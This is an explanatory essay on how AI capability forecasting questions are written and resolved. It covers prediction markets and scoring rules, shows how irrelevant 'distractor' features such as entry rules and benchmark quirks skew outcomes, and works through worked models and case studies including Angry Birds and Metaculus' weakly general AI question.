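# Resolution criteria and distractor features in AI capability forecasts

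## How a forecasting question is written and settled

A forecasting question asks about a future event in a way that lets people answer with a probability and check the outcome later. Questions about AI capability ask what AI systems will be able to do, such as pass an exam, prove a theorem or take over a job. Each question has resolution criteria, the written rules that determine which outcome settles it and how. For AI questions, the criteria usually name an event that outsiders can observe, such as the award of a prize or the reporting of a score, and this event can fail to happen even when the technology is good enough. The cause is often a distractor feature, a part of the wording, participants or conditions that changes the outcome but is irrelevant to what the question is meant to find out.

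### The parts of a question

The title states the question in one line, and the resolution criteria appear below it. They include a deadline and normally a resolution source, which is the body, website or person whose statement decides the outcome. For example, the contract *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* on the American exchange Kalshi resolves to Yes if an AI has won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, before January 1, 2026. Its rules list the IMO Grand Challenge Committee and the trading firm XTX Markets as the sources for verifying the win.

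Only the resolution criteria determine how a forecasting question is settled. The forecasting website Metaculus adds a background section to its questions, but the criteria take precedence where the two conflict. The title doesn't affect the outcome either, so a title that makes a stronger claim than the criteria will mislead anyone who reads no further. Before approving a question, Metaculus moderators check every title for claims stronger or weaker than the criteria.

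A question also has dates that are easy to confuse with its deadline. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* distinguish the open date (when forecasting starts), the close date (after which nobody can change a forecast) and the resolution date (when the site expects to know the answer). Only the deadline in the question's text is binding, and the resolution date is often a guess.

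The same guidelines recommend a test that they credit to the political scientist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a clairvoyant who could see the future would be able to say definitively whether its criteria had been met. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" fails, because nobody has said how to tell such a goal from one the creators did supply. Metaculus suggests replacing a question like this with several narrower ones that pass. It also rejects most questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve. Both rules are sensible, and both encourage writers to ask what someone will have published about AI's capabilities rather than what AI can do.

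### Benchmarks and leaderboards

Much of what people publish about AI systems is benchmark results. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so that different systems get comparable numbers, such as the percentage of problems solved. The number depends on how the test is run as well as on the system. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says that before evaluators compare results, they have to consider how they generated the outputs, including the model's settings, and how they scored them.

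Forecasters often use LMArena, a leaderboard that ranks chatbots by the votes of people who compare two answers to the same prompt. Polymarket, a market where people trade on future events, offered a question on which company would have the best AI model at the end of June 2026. Accrue's *Will Company F have the best AI model* reproduces the rules, which defined "best" as the highest LMArena score at noon Eastern time on June 30 with "style control" switched off. Style control is a statistical correction for the length and formatting of answers, which sway voters. If two companies tied, the one that came first in the alphabet won. A similar question, recorded in Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has top AI model end of June?*, used the ranking with style control on, so two companies could each have "the best model" at the same moment.

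### Where people forecast, and who resolves

On Manifold, people bet with mana, a play money that can't be converted to cash. Anyone can create a market, and its creator resolves it, using personal judgment where the question calls for it. Traders therefore have to predict how the creator will resolve the question as well as what will happen. Moderators overturn a resolution only in exceptional circumstances. If the creator has gone silent and the criteria are unclear, three moderators can resolve the market if they all agree on one reading. Otherwise, they can cancel it and return the mana. The site's founders chose this arrangement deliberately. In *Create a prediction market in two minutes on Manifold*, they compare markets that require objective criteria to the drunk who searches under the streetlight because the light is better there.

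On Polymarket, where people trade with real money, anyone may propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750, according to the company. Anyone else then has two hours to dispute the proposal by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the proposal stands. A first dispute opens a second round of proposals. If there is a second dispute, both sides have a day or two to submit evidence before holders of a digital token called UMA vote on the outcome. Once the outcome is final, each winning share pays $1 and the losing shares become worthless. Polymarket may issue clarifications while a market is open, but they can't change the fundamental intent of the question.

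Kalshi also deals in real money, but it decides each result itself. Kalshi's *Market Outcomes* explains that the exchange uses the contract's rules and the source named in them. A short summary of the rules appears beside the price, and a longer document contains the full terms. Differences between the two can cost a trader money. In an example from Kalshi's *Prediction Markets 101*, a contract on whether the President will say "immigrant" at a press conference might count "immigrants" as a Yes but not count "immigration".

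Metaculus users state probabilities directly rather than trading on a market. The site combines their forecasts into a median that gives recent ones more weight, and it scores each forecaster once the answer is known. Some questions belong to tournaments with cash prizes. Only the site's administrators can resolve a question. Besides resolving it Yes or No, they can declare it Ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened, or annul it if the facts are clear but the question rested on an assumption that turned out to be false. Nobody receives a score in either case. For a few unusually important questions, Metaculus appoints a resolution council of one or more named people to decide the outcome.

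Two people can also bet against each other, but they have to agree on a judge as well as the terms. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* recounts a bet that Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris made in 2016 on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured animal product for under $100. As the deadline approached, it was unclear what counted as "regularly", as selling, or even as a restaurant, so an arbiter had to supply definitions.

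Surveys of AI researchers produce some of the most widely quoted forecasts, but they have no resolver. Respondents give probabilities or dates, the organizers publish the distribution, and nobody scores the answers afterward.

### Reading a price as a probability

A share that pays $1 if the answer is Yes and nothing otherwise has an expected value, in dollars, equal to the probability of Yes. In Manifold's example, a share is priced at 50 cents, and a trader who thinks the true chance is 60% buys because they expect to make 10 cents per share. Buying raises the price, and selling by traders who think it is too high lowers it, until the two sides balance. By convention, a price of 70 cents therefore implies a chance of roughly 70%.

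The economist Charles Manski objected in 2004 that there was little theory behind the convention of reading prediction market prices as probabilities, since a price also reflects how much money each trader has and how much risk each will take. Wolfers and Zitzewitz responded in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (2006) by giving conditions under which the price equals the traders' average belief. They also showed that in a broad class of models the price is usually close to that average even when those conditions fail.

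The average belief can be tested for calibration. Forecasts are calibrated if events given a probability *p* happen with frequency *p*, the standard definition used in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026). Betting markets tend to show a favorite–longshot bias, in which contracts on unlikely outcomes are priced too high and contracts on likely ones too low. The error also varies over a contract's life. In *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, Moshrefi (2026) fitted calibration models to 23 million trades on Kalshi's sports contracts and found that prices were essentially calibrated in the middle of a contract's life but well off as expiry approached. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) points out that good average accuracy can hide such errors, especially for prices near zero or one dollar. These results come from sport and weather, where thousands of contracts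 settle. Questions about AI are far fewer and many run for years, so a price of 4 cents on a distant AI milestone deserves less trust than a price of 40 cents.

Even a perfectly calibrated price is a probability of one thing only, that the question will resolve Yes.

### Target capability and settling event

A forecasting question is meant to establish whether AI could do a stated task, called the target capability, by a stated date. The question resolves Yes only after the settling event, which is the observable event its criteria require.

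Suppose a conservation charity wants to know whether AI will be able to identify birds by their song as well as the best human experts by the end of 2028. A question writer needs a checkable outcome, so the question will resolve Yes if a computer program wins an annual birdsong contest by December 31, 2028. That year, a university laboratory builds a program that beats the reigning champion's score on the contest's old recordings, but the laboratory is busy with other work and never enters. A human wins as usual, and the question resolves No, which is correct under its criteria even though the capability existed. The question might also resolve Yes without the capability, if a mediocre program won in a year when the best human contestants stayed home.

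A forecaster who anticipated this might have been 90% sure that the capability would exist by the deadline, but seen only a two-in-three chance that, if it did, someone would enter a program and win. Ignoring lucky wins by programs without the capability, her probability that the question would resolve Yes was 0.9 × 2/3, or 60%. Despite her confidence in the technology, at a market price of 75 cents for Yes she would have expected to lose 15 cents on each Yes share and to profit by betting on No.

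Scored sites give her the same incentive by another route. They use proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster gets the best average score by stating her real probability for the recorded outcome. Not every plausible rule has this property. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* considers a rule that simply pays the probability placed on the correct answer. Someone forecasting whether a fair die will land on six would then average 0.72 by stating the true 17% and 0.80 by stating 5%, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Metaculus uses logarithms instead. For a yes-or-no question its Baseline score is

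100 × (1 + log₂ *P*),

where *P* is the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. A forecast of 50% scores zero whatever happens, and confident errors cost far more than confident successes earn.

If our forecaster enters her 60%, she scores about +26 on a Yes and −32 on a No, for an expected score of +3. If she enters 90%, her view of the technology, she is answering the question the charity had in mind instead of the one written. She then scores +85 on a Yes and −232 on a No. Because she thinks the written question has only a 60% chance of resolving Yes, her expected score is −42.

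Metaculus argues that it is fairer to follow the text. It compares resolution criteria to a legal contract because forecasters agreed to be judged by those words. Otherwise, two careful readers who interpreted them differently would get different scores through no fault of their own. *Systematizing Epistemics* instead proposes that the intent behind a question should guide its resolution where ambiguity is unavoidable. That would have helped with the restaurant bet but not with the birdsong question, which is unambiguous. The contest took place and no program won it, so every reader of the criteria would agree that the answer is No.

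### What the forecasts are for

Governments want capability forecasts to make policy before a capability arrives. The second International AI Safety Report, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers what general-purpose AI can do now and how that might change. It makes no policy recommendations and aims to give decision-makers evidence, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* (2026). Metaculus runs tournaments with government agencies and nonprofits for a similar purpose. Companies and charities want forecasts to help them plan, and people who disagree about AI want a way to find out who was right.

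These users need different things from a question. Metaculus observes that some questions are meant to track what an organization will do or announce, while others use the organization's statement only as an approximation to the truth, and that it is often unclear which the writer meant. The organizers of the birdsong contest want to know whether a computer program will enter and win, so that they can decide whether they need a rule about programs. The question as written is exactly right for them. The charity is deciding whether to train another generation of volunteers to survey birds by ear. It would take the No as a reason to go ahead, even though the laboratory's program would already be good enough to do the work.

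## What makes a feature of a question a distractor

In the birdsong question, the outcome depended on whether a busy laboratory would fill in an entry form, which had nothing to do with how well its program recognized birds. A feature of a question is a distractor if it passes two tests:

- If the feature changed while the target capability stayed the same, the probability of a Yes would change.
- If the feature changed, an AI would still have to be able to do exactly the same thing to count as having the target capability.

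An entry deadline passes both tests. A program that arrives a day late can't win, but it recognizes birds as well as it did the day before. The standard for winning fails the second test. Requiring the program to beat the reigning champion rather than the average contestant would make a Yes less likely, but the program would also have to be better. The color of the trophy fails the first test because it doesn't affect who wins.

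Let Y mean that the question resolves Yes, C that the capability exists by the deadline, and D that the feature is present. The first test requires that P(Y | C, D) differ from P(Y | C, not D), or that P(Y | not C, D) differ from P(Y | not C, not D), where the vertical bar means "given". The second test depends on what the capability consists of, which probabilities can't determine. For example, laboratories mostly enter contests they expect to win, so an entry is good evidence that a program can recognize birds, but entering a contest is not part of that ability.

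### Other names for the problem

Few writers on forecasting call these features distractors. In educational testing, the word usually means a wrong option in a multiple-choice question. The political scientist Allan Dafoe approached the same problem by describing what a question without distractors would look like. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, listed properties that forecasting targets should have, and one of them is to be an accurate indicator rather than a noisy one. If E is the occurrence or near occurrence of some important event, and Y means that the target has been reached, an accurate indicator satisfies two conditions:

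P(Y | E) ≈ 1 and P(not Y | not E) ≈ 1.

A smoke alarm with a dead battery fails the first condition because a fire doesn't set it off, and one that goes off whenever someone makes toast fails the second. Dafoe mentions two ways a forecasting target can go wrong. People may be able to "game" it, reaching the target while the important event is still far off. The target may also depend on something irrelevant, such as whether researchers adopt it as a symbol. A famous problem attracts more attempts than an equally hard but obscure one.

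Dafoe lists accuracy separately from being well specified. Being well specified covers Tetlock's clairvoyant test, which the birdsong question passes easily even though it is a noisy indicator. Relevance is separate too, since a question can perfectly track an event that isn't worth knowing about.

A second name, "trivial pathways", comes from the AI Forecasting Dictionary, a set of conventions for interpreting AI terms that Lagerros and Goldhaber (2019) published as *Dictionary*. Its page *Best practices for question writing* warns against questions in which an unrelated causal route to resolution "screens off" the intended ones. Its examples include questions about AI players of Angry Birds and Dota 2 that depended mainly on whether anyone would build a new one. A distractor can have a small effect, but it creates a trivial pathway when it accounts for most of the uncertainty in the outcome.

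Psychologists who design exams had encountered this problem long before. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) distinguished two ways that something irrelevant can distort a score. "Construct-irrelevant difficulty" makes scores too low, as when a test of subject knowledge includes passages that poor readers can't follow. "Construct-irrelevant easiness" makes them too high, as when some candidates already know the passage in a reading test. These errors correspond to failures of Dafoe's first and second conditions.

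AI researchers have begun to borrow from this tradition. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines 56 benchmarks for convergent validity (whether tests of the same thing agree) and discriminant validity (whether tests of different things give distinct results). It cites earlier work in which models' rankings on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with their general capability. A better safety score may therefore partly reflect greater general capability.

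### Screening off

The term "screening off" comes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) explains it with a barometer. A falling barometer often precedes a storm because a drop in air pressure causes both. Once someone knows that the pressure has dropped, the barometer provides no further information about the storm, which is just as likely if the barometer is broken and doesn't move.

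Z screens off X from Y if P(Y | Z, X) = P(Y | Z), meaning that someone who knows Z learns nothing more about Y from X. LessWrong's *Screening off* gives the example of expert opinion. If experts believe something only because of certain arguments, their belief adds no evidence for someone who has already assessed those arguments.

In the birdsong question, if no program enters, the answer is No whether or not a capable program exists. The lack of an entry therefore screens off the capability from the outcome. If a program does enter, the capability matters, because a good program is more likely to win than a bad one. The Dictionary is right to put "screens off" in quotation marks, because in Reichenbach's account a common cause screens off its effects from each other whether it is present or absent, while here the screening off happens only when there is no entry. But if an entry is unlikely,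 a forecaster will learn more from asking about the laboratory's plans than from studying how computers recognize birdsong.

### Other faults in a question

The Dictionary's page lists five other faults that can spoil a question. They need different fixes, so it helps to distinguish them from distractors.

| Fault | Example | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | A question about "AGI", or artificial general intelligence | The term has many meanings, so forecasters answer different questions |
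| Underspecification | A question resolves Yes if a journal article finds that software transcribes speech better than people, and an article finds this in some domains only | The criteria don't cover what happened |
| Spurious resolution | A question about deaths in an incident in the contested South China Sea resolves Yes because a battleship accidentally runs over a fishing boat | An event fits the words but not the intention |
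| Failed parameter tuning | Will global investment in AI research and development be below $100 trillion in 2020? | The answer is obvious in advance |
| Bad incentives | Will the world end in 2024? | Forecasters enter the lowest probability allowed, because nobody could collect a reward for a Yes |

A distractor can determine the answer to a question even when nobody disputes how to resolve it, as happened in the birdsong contest. This distinguishes distractors from ambiguity and underspecification, which lead to arguments over resolution.

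Spurious resolution is the problem most similar to a distractor, and the two can overlap. But spurious resolution requires an odd event, while a distractor can keep the answer at No under ordinary circumstances. Failed parameter tuning leaves forecasters with too little uncertainty, whereas a distractor makes them uncertain about the wrong thing. Bad incentives make forecasters misreport their beliefs. With a distractor, even an honest probability of a Yes can mislead a reader who takes it for a forecast of the technology.

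### A simple model

A simple model shows how much difference distractors can make. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented:

P(yes) = P(C) × *a* × *e* × *v* + P(not C) × *f*.

P(C) is the probability that the capability exists by the deadline. If it does, *a* is the chance that someone attempts the task, *e* is the chance that the attempt is eligible, and *v* is the chance that the resolution source reports and accepts the result in time. Each of these factors is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, so the steps don't need to be independent. The last term covers false positives, where *f* is the chance of a Yes without the capability.

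For the birdsong question, suppose that P(C) is 0.8. A laboratory with a capable program would enter it with probability 0.7. The organizers haven't decided whether to admit programs, so *e* is 0.5. If a capable program did compete, there is a 0.9 chance that it would win and that the organizers would confirm the result before the deadline. A poor program has a 0.02 chance of a lucky win. Then

P(yes) = 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.252 + 0.004 = 0.256.

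None of the three obstacles looks overwhelming, but together they leave a capable program with a 31.5% chance of producing a Yes. A forecaster who is 80% sure of the technology should therefore give a Yes only about a 26% chance. In Dafoe's terms, P(Y | E) is 0.315 and P(not Y | not E) is 0.98, so the question badly fails the first condition and nearly satisfies the second.

The answers are correspondingly lopsided as evidence. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the capability after a No is

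P(C | no) = 0.8 × (1 − 0.315) / (1 − 0.256) ≈ 0.74,

and after a Yes it is 0.252 / 0.256, or about 0.98. A No is the more likely answer by far, and it should barely change anyone's mind. The charity that took it as a reason to train another generation of volunteers would be acting on a 26% chance that the technology was missing.

In this model, a trivial pathway dominates in the sense that it accounts for most of the uncertainty about the outcome. Statisticians measure the uncertainty of a yes-or-no outcome by its variance, *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is 50%. If the forecaster learned only whether the capability will exist, the variance would fall by about 7% on average. If she instead learned only whether a capable program, if one existed, would enter, qualify and gain acceptance in time, the variance would fall by about 73% on average, assuming that this is independent of whether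 the capability exists.

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) uses a related measure of how informative a forecasting question is. The measure is how much a person should expect the question's answer to reduce their uncertainty about another question, as a percentage of the most that any answer could reduce it. By that measure, the birdsong question would provide about 10% of the possible information about the capability, or about 95% if *a*, *e* and *v* were all 1.

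### From a price back to the capability

A reader who knows the market price can run the model in reverse. If the price *p* equals the probability of a Yes, then

P(C) = (*p* − *f*) / (*aev* − *f*).

At 25.6 cents, this gives 0.236 / 0.295, which is the original 0.80. The weakness of the method is that the reader has to supply the other numbers, and small disagreements about them matter. Here is the result for different values of *e*, with the price and everything else unchanged:

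| Chance that an attempt is eligible (*e*) | Chance of a Yes given the capability (*aev*) | Implied P(C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.252 | above 1, so impossible |
| 0.5 | 0.315 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.378 | 0.66 |
| 0.8 | 0.504 | 0.49 |
| 1.0 | 0.630 | 0.39 |

Two people can therefore look at the same price and disagree about whether the capability is likely, only because one expects stricter organizers. The impossible value in the first row shows that the price and the other estimates can't all be right. Anyone who wants to learn about AI from such a price should check the eligibility rules first, because in this example they could change the answer by more than 40 percentage points.

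The price may need a correction too. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* found that Kalshi prices more than a month before a contract closed tended to be too close to 50%. On average, matching the outcomes required multiplying the log odds implied by the price by about 1.32. Applying that factor alone to a price of 25.6 cents gives a probability of about 20% and lowers the implied P(C) from 0.80 to 0.60, but the right factor for AI questions is unknown.

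For very cheap contracts, even the direction of the correction is uncertain. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, studied 588 million Polymarket trades. Purchases below 10 cents lost 6.3 cents per dollar when every contract counted equally, but gained 4.1 cents when the researchers first grouped related contracts by event. The false-positive rate also matters more at low prices. At 4 cents, with the other numbers as before, raising *f* from 0.01 to 0.03 cuts the implied P(C) from about 10% to under 4%.

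### Why extra requirements push forecasts later

Question writers have good reason to require a recognized contest, an official announcement or a named judge, because they want to prevent arguments about the outcome. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a trade-off between rigor and relevance: the questions that people can resolve most rigorously may be only loosely connected to what matters.

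When a writer joins requirements with "and", the question can't resolve Yes until all of them are met, so each added requirement can only delay a Yes or make it less likely. Suppose the birdsong contest is held every year, and a capable program has the same 31.5% chance of producing a Yes each time. The program would need a little over three contests on average, and would have a 15% chance of still not producing a Yes after five. Forecasters who answer the written question correctly will give dates well after they expect the capability to arrive. A reader who mistakes these dates for forecasts of the technology will think AI is further away than the forecasters do.

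Joining requirements with "or" makes a Yes easier to reach. If the charity also accepted a win on the contest's old recordings, the laboratory could make the question resolve Yes without entering the contest. McCaslin and colleagues observe that "or" is useful when one signal is reliable but misses too many of the relevant cases, as the contest does.

Removing strict rules allows more false positives. Suppose dropping the eligibility rule raises *e* to 1 but raises *f* from 0.02 to 0.10, because more poor programs get a chance to win by luck. A Yes would then raise the probability of the capability to 0.96 rather than 0.98, and a No would lower it to 0.62 rather than 0.74. The charity would therefore learn much more from a No, with only slightly less confidence in a Yes.

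### When a Yes comes too easily

The error goes in the opposite direction when an AI system can meet the criteria without having the capability. Developers may tune a system to a particular test, or its training data may have included the answers. Choosing the best score from many systems makes this worse, because the top system is likely to be one that suited the test unusually well or got lucky.

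These false positives matter most when the capability is unlikely. Suppose that P(C) is 0.05, that a capable system has a 90% chance of producing a Yes (*aev* = 0.9), and that an incapable one has a 10% chance. The probability of a Yes is then 14%, nearly three times the probability of the capability. Even after a Yes, the probability of the capability is only 32%.

SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, tests whether a model can fix problems in open-source software projects by changing the code. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, a change passes if automated tests that the model doesn't see indicate that it fixes the problem and breaks nothing else. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide which changes their projects accept, reviewed 296 changes written by AI. The Decoder's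 *Half of AI written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

The maintainers were also an imperfect standard. When METR had them judge 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, they approved only 68%. METR therefore reports its scores relative to that figure. Even so, a question that resolves on the benchmark score will overstate how often AI can do work that maintainers would accept.

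The same kind of test can also wrongly push a question toward No. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that tests can be too strict when they check for one particular fix, so a model that solves the problem another way may fail. Scores also depend on how evaluators run the benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records that scores rose significantly in February 2026 after the organization upgraded the software around the models and changed its limits on text length. That upgrade could have changed the answer from No to Yes on a question with a threshold between the old and new scores.

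Question writers can estimate the false-positive rate before they publish. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, faced a similar problem in designing a test of how well people work with AI, because a candidate with no skill could paste the task into the AI and submit its reply. The researchers recommend measuring in advance how often this succeeds, using the strongest low-effort strategy rather than the most obvious one. In their grading tests, one plain copier in 155 reached the passing standard. Forecasting question writers can similarly look for the easiest route to a Yes and check whether an existing system could already take it.

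### Distractors depend on the purpose

One objection to the definition is that many people care about the things it sets aside. An economist who studies employment wants to know whether companies will adopt AI, and an investor may want to know whether a particular company will enter a contest. A question that excluded attempts and adoption would omit what matters most to them.

The objection is right about these readers, and it rules out any fixed list of distractors. But the definition still holds, because it refers to a target capability, which depends on what someone wants to find out. Messick makes the same allowance for exams. Difficult reading passages distort a test of subject knowledge, but they belong in a test meant to predict success in a job that requires both knowledge and reading. In Messick's view, validity is a property of the conclusions people draw from a score, not of the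 test itself.

Whether an unused capability matters depends on how many people would have to use it before it had a serious effect. A stronger version of the objection, that nobody should care about an unused capability because it has no effects, overlooks this. AI has little effect on wages until many employers adopt it. But one group with a system that can break into power stations could do serious damage on its first attempt, so a government that waits to see an attempt would act too late. Even the charity needs to know about a program that nobody has entered in a contest, because it could ask the laboratory for a copy.

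Although the definition depends on a purpose, people can't use it to dismiss any result they dislike as a distraction. Once they have said what they want to know, the two tests apply to each feature of the question. But question writers often don't state a purpose, and without one there is no way to tell which features are distractors. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, argues that forecasts are most valuable when someone commissions them for a specific decision, but that AI forecasts have mostly aimed at a general understanding of the field.

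A question can also serve one purpose well and another badly. McCaslin and colleagues compared questions drawn from expert interviews with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones about whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Only eight forecasters supplied the ratings, so the exact ratio means little. They add that popular questions often matter more in themselves than as indicators of something else. A low score on their measure is therefore not a flaw in a question whose readers want to know about the event itself.

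The organizers of the birdsong contest are readers of that kind, so they can use the price of 25.6 cents without adjusting it, except for any bias in the market. The charity has to estimate *a*, *e*, *v* and *f* before it can use the same price.

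## Whether anyone attempts the task

In the birdsong model, *a* was the chance that a laboratory with a capable program would enter it in the contest, and its value in the example was 0.7. For many AI questions, *a* is far lower because an attempt takes months of skilled work and the few groups that could make one plan to work on other things.

### Angry Birds and Dota 2

In Angry Birds, players fling birds from a slingshot to knock down structures and destroy the pigs inside. Programs compete at the game in a yearly contest. In 2019, *Best practices for question writing* used the game to illustrate trivial pathways. The date when AI would play it at a superhuman level, without hardcoded knowledge, depended on whether anyone with enough money and skill would decide to work on it, because the contest drew little interest and performance had even declined over the years. A forecaster might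 instead have studied how well computers simulate physics.

Forecasters repeatedly expected AI to beat humans at Angry Birds soon, but it didn't. Metaculus' *Will AI defeat human in the 2017 Angry Birds challenge?* (2016) had a community forecast of 60% and resolved to No. In a 2016 survey of 352 AI researchers, the median respondent gave AI an even chance of beating the best human players by 2020. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the essayist Scott Alexander graded the survey's forecasts for its 32 tasks and found that Angry Birds was the only one on which the experts' 90% range had already proved wrong. When a second survey repeated the questions in 2022, respondents again expected AI to succeed at Angry Birds before any other task.

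According to *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey*, the main reason was that no laboratory had seriously tried. It expresses less confidence that trying would have been enough. Its rough guess is a 40–50% chance that the top laboratories would have achieved two of the following four survey tasks if they had spent the previous year on them: Angry Birds, folding laundry, learning Go from relatively few games, and beating human novices at half of Atari games after only 20 minutes of training.

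His doubt matters because, as far as anyone knows, no finished Angry Birds champion was sitting unused in a laboratory, as the birdsong program was. A No is accurate if the question is meant to find out whether such a program exists, since the lack of work is a reason for its absence. But if the purpose is to find out what a good laboratory could build within a year, the lack of work is a distractor, and *a* has to cover the decision to build a program as well as the decision to enter it.

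The Dota 2 example depends on a single company, OpenAI, which had built a program called OpenAI Five to play this team computer game. The question asks how sample-efficient the best Dota 2 program will be in 2020, meaning how little practice it needs to reach a given standard. If nobody builds a new program, the answer is OpenAI Five's figure, however much training methods have improved. A forecaster could do well by guessing OpenAI's plans and ignoring research on how programs learn complex games with hidden information. The same guide's third example asks whether the computing power used in the largest AI experiment would fail to grow 32-fold over some two-year period. A forecaster could answer that by counting how often anyone runs a very big experiment.

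### Metaculus' "weakly general AI" question

*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) is one of the most popular AI questions on Metaculus. It resolves when a single system meets four requirements:

- It reliably passes a Turing test, in which judges chat with a program and a person and try to tell which is which. The test must be of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize.
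- It scores at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to.
- It reaches the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam. It must work from images of the pages and have fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
- It learns the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen alone and explores all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

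The system also has to be unified enough to, for example, explain its answer to an SAT problem or describe objects in the game. This rules out bundling four specialized programs together.

The two written tests have been within reach for years. In February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick credited GPT-3 (2020) with passing the Winograd test and GPT-4 (2023) with passing the SAT, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). The GPT-3 date may be too early, since the criteria call for a hardened version of the test. The limit on training data is a bigger obstacle. In the comments on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a trader predicted that no developer would remove SAT questions from a training run just to satisfy Metaculus. A model could therefore do well on an exam it had never seen and still be ineligible. The limit guards against memorized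 answers, but a newly written exam would do so more easily.

Mollick also counted the Turing test as passed, by GPT-4.5 in 2025, but this claim is weaker. People took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, but as a trader noted in the comments on Manifold's *AGI When?*, the test lasted only five minutes. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* describes a much harder format. In the 2018 finals, four judges each spent four 25-minute rounds questioning one program and one human, and they could target any weakness they noticed. A program had to fool half the judges to win silver, and the best program that year won only bronze.

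The organizers of the Loebner Prize last held it in 2019, in a format without judges, and then discontinued it. Metaculus opened *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* in 2021 and resolved it as Ambiguous within about a month, probably because there was no longer a prize to win. The weakly general AI question survived because it accepts any test of the same type, but somebody has to organize one. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor avoided this problem in their bet on whether a computer will pass a Turing test by 2029. According to Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, the Long Now Foundation will arrange the test, and no other test counts.

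Mollick considered only Montezuma's Revenge unfinished. The player collects keys, opens doors and avoids traps, and points come so rarely that a program learning by trial and error gets little guidance. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) notes that a player can complete the first level after visiting only 15 of its 24 rooms, so completing it isn't enough for Metaculus. *TopoExplore* (2026) compared two programs designed for exploration. Each reached the last room in about 60% of its runs, and the successful runs took a median of 42 to 43 million frames. At the game's 60 frames a second, 100 hours is 21.6 million frames, about half the median for a successful run.

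General-purpose models have had a different weakness. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) found that GPT-4o identified the need to fetch the key but consistently failed to carry out the moves. GPT-4o is now old, and in 2026 a hobbyist had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra play through Portal, a three-dimensional puzzle game, on its own, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. A system that can finish Portal may well be able to explore 24 rooms of a much older game, but somebody has to run it, record the hours and publish the result.

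AI companies have little reason to attempt the task. They prefer to report tests that impress customers and worry rivals, and the announcement of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* highlights its scores on FrontierMath, ARC-AGI-3 and ExploitBench. A pronoun test or a school exam would add nothing to those results. The Turing test would take extra work, because the model has to hide what it knows and avoid refusing requests the way commercial models do. One trader on Manifold sold their shares in a market on human-level AI because they expected restrictions on how human a model may appear to delay an answer by years. Academics would gain little from repeating tests that models have already mastered.

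One blogger attempted the task because of the Metaculus question, with a small amount of research funding. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* describes the attempt, which used Operator, an OpenAI agent that controls a web browser. Operator couldn't see well enough to play Montezuma's Revenge, so the blogger built a simpler game, which Operator completed after some advice. Although AI still didn't satisfy the requirement as worded, the blogger concluded that it now satisfied the original intention.

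In mid-2025, the median forecast on Metaculus was that the question would resolve in February 2027. By October 2025 the median had moved to October 2027, and in June 2026 Metaculus showed June 2028. Models improved greatly over that year, yet the forecast date moved back by 16 months. The last two forecasts were both two years ahead of the day on which people made them. A constant chance of someone completing the tests would produce this pattern. If that chance is *p* per year, the median wait in years is

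ln(0.5) / ln(1 − *p*),

which comes to two years when *p* is 29%. As long as nobody completes the tests, the median date moves back by one day each day. Forecasters may also have changed their minds about the technology, and the dates alone can't separate the two explanations.

The question was still open in the second half of 2026, when the Metaculus median was September 3, 2027, about a year ahead. In the same simple model, that implies a 50% chance per year. Better models probably account for some of the change, since they make the game easier and an attempt cheaper. But the median forecasts when somebody will have run and reported four tests on one system, and most of the abilities tested will be several years old by then.

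### Tests that people stop running

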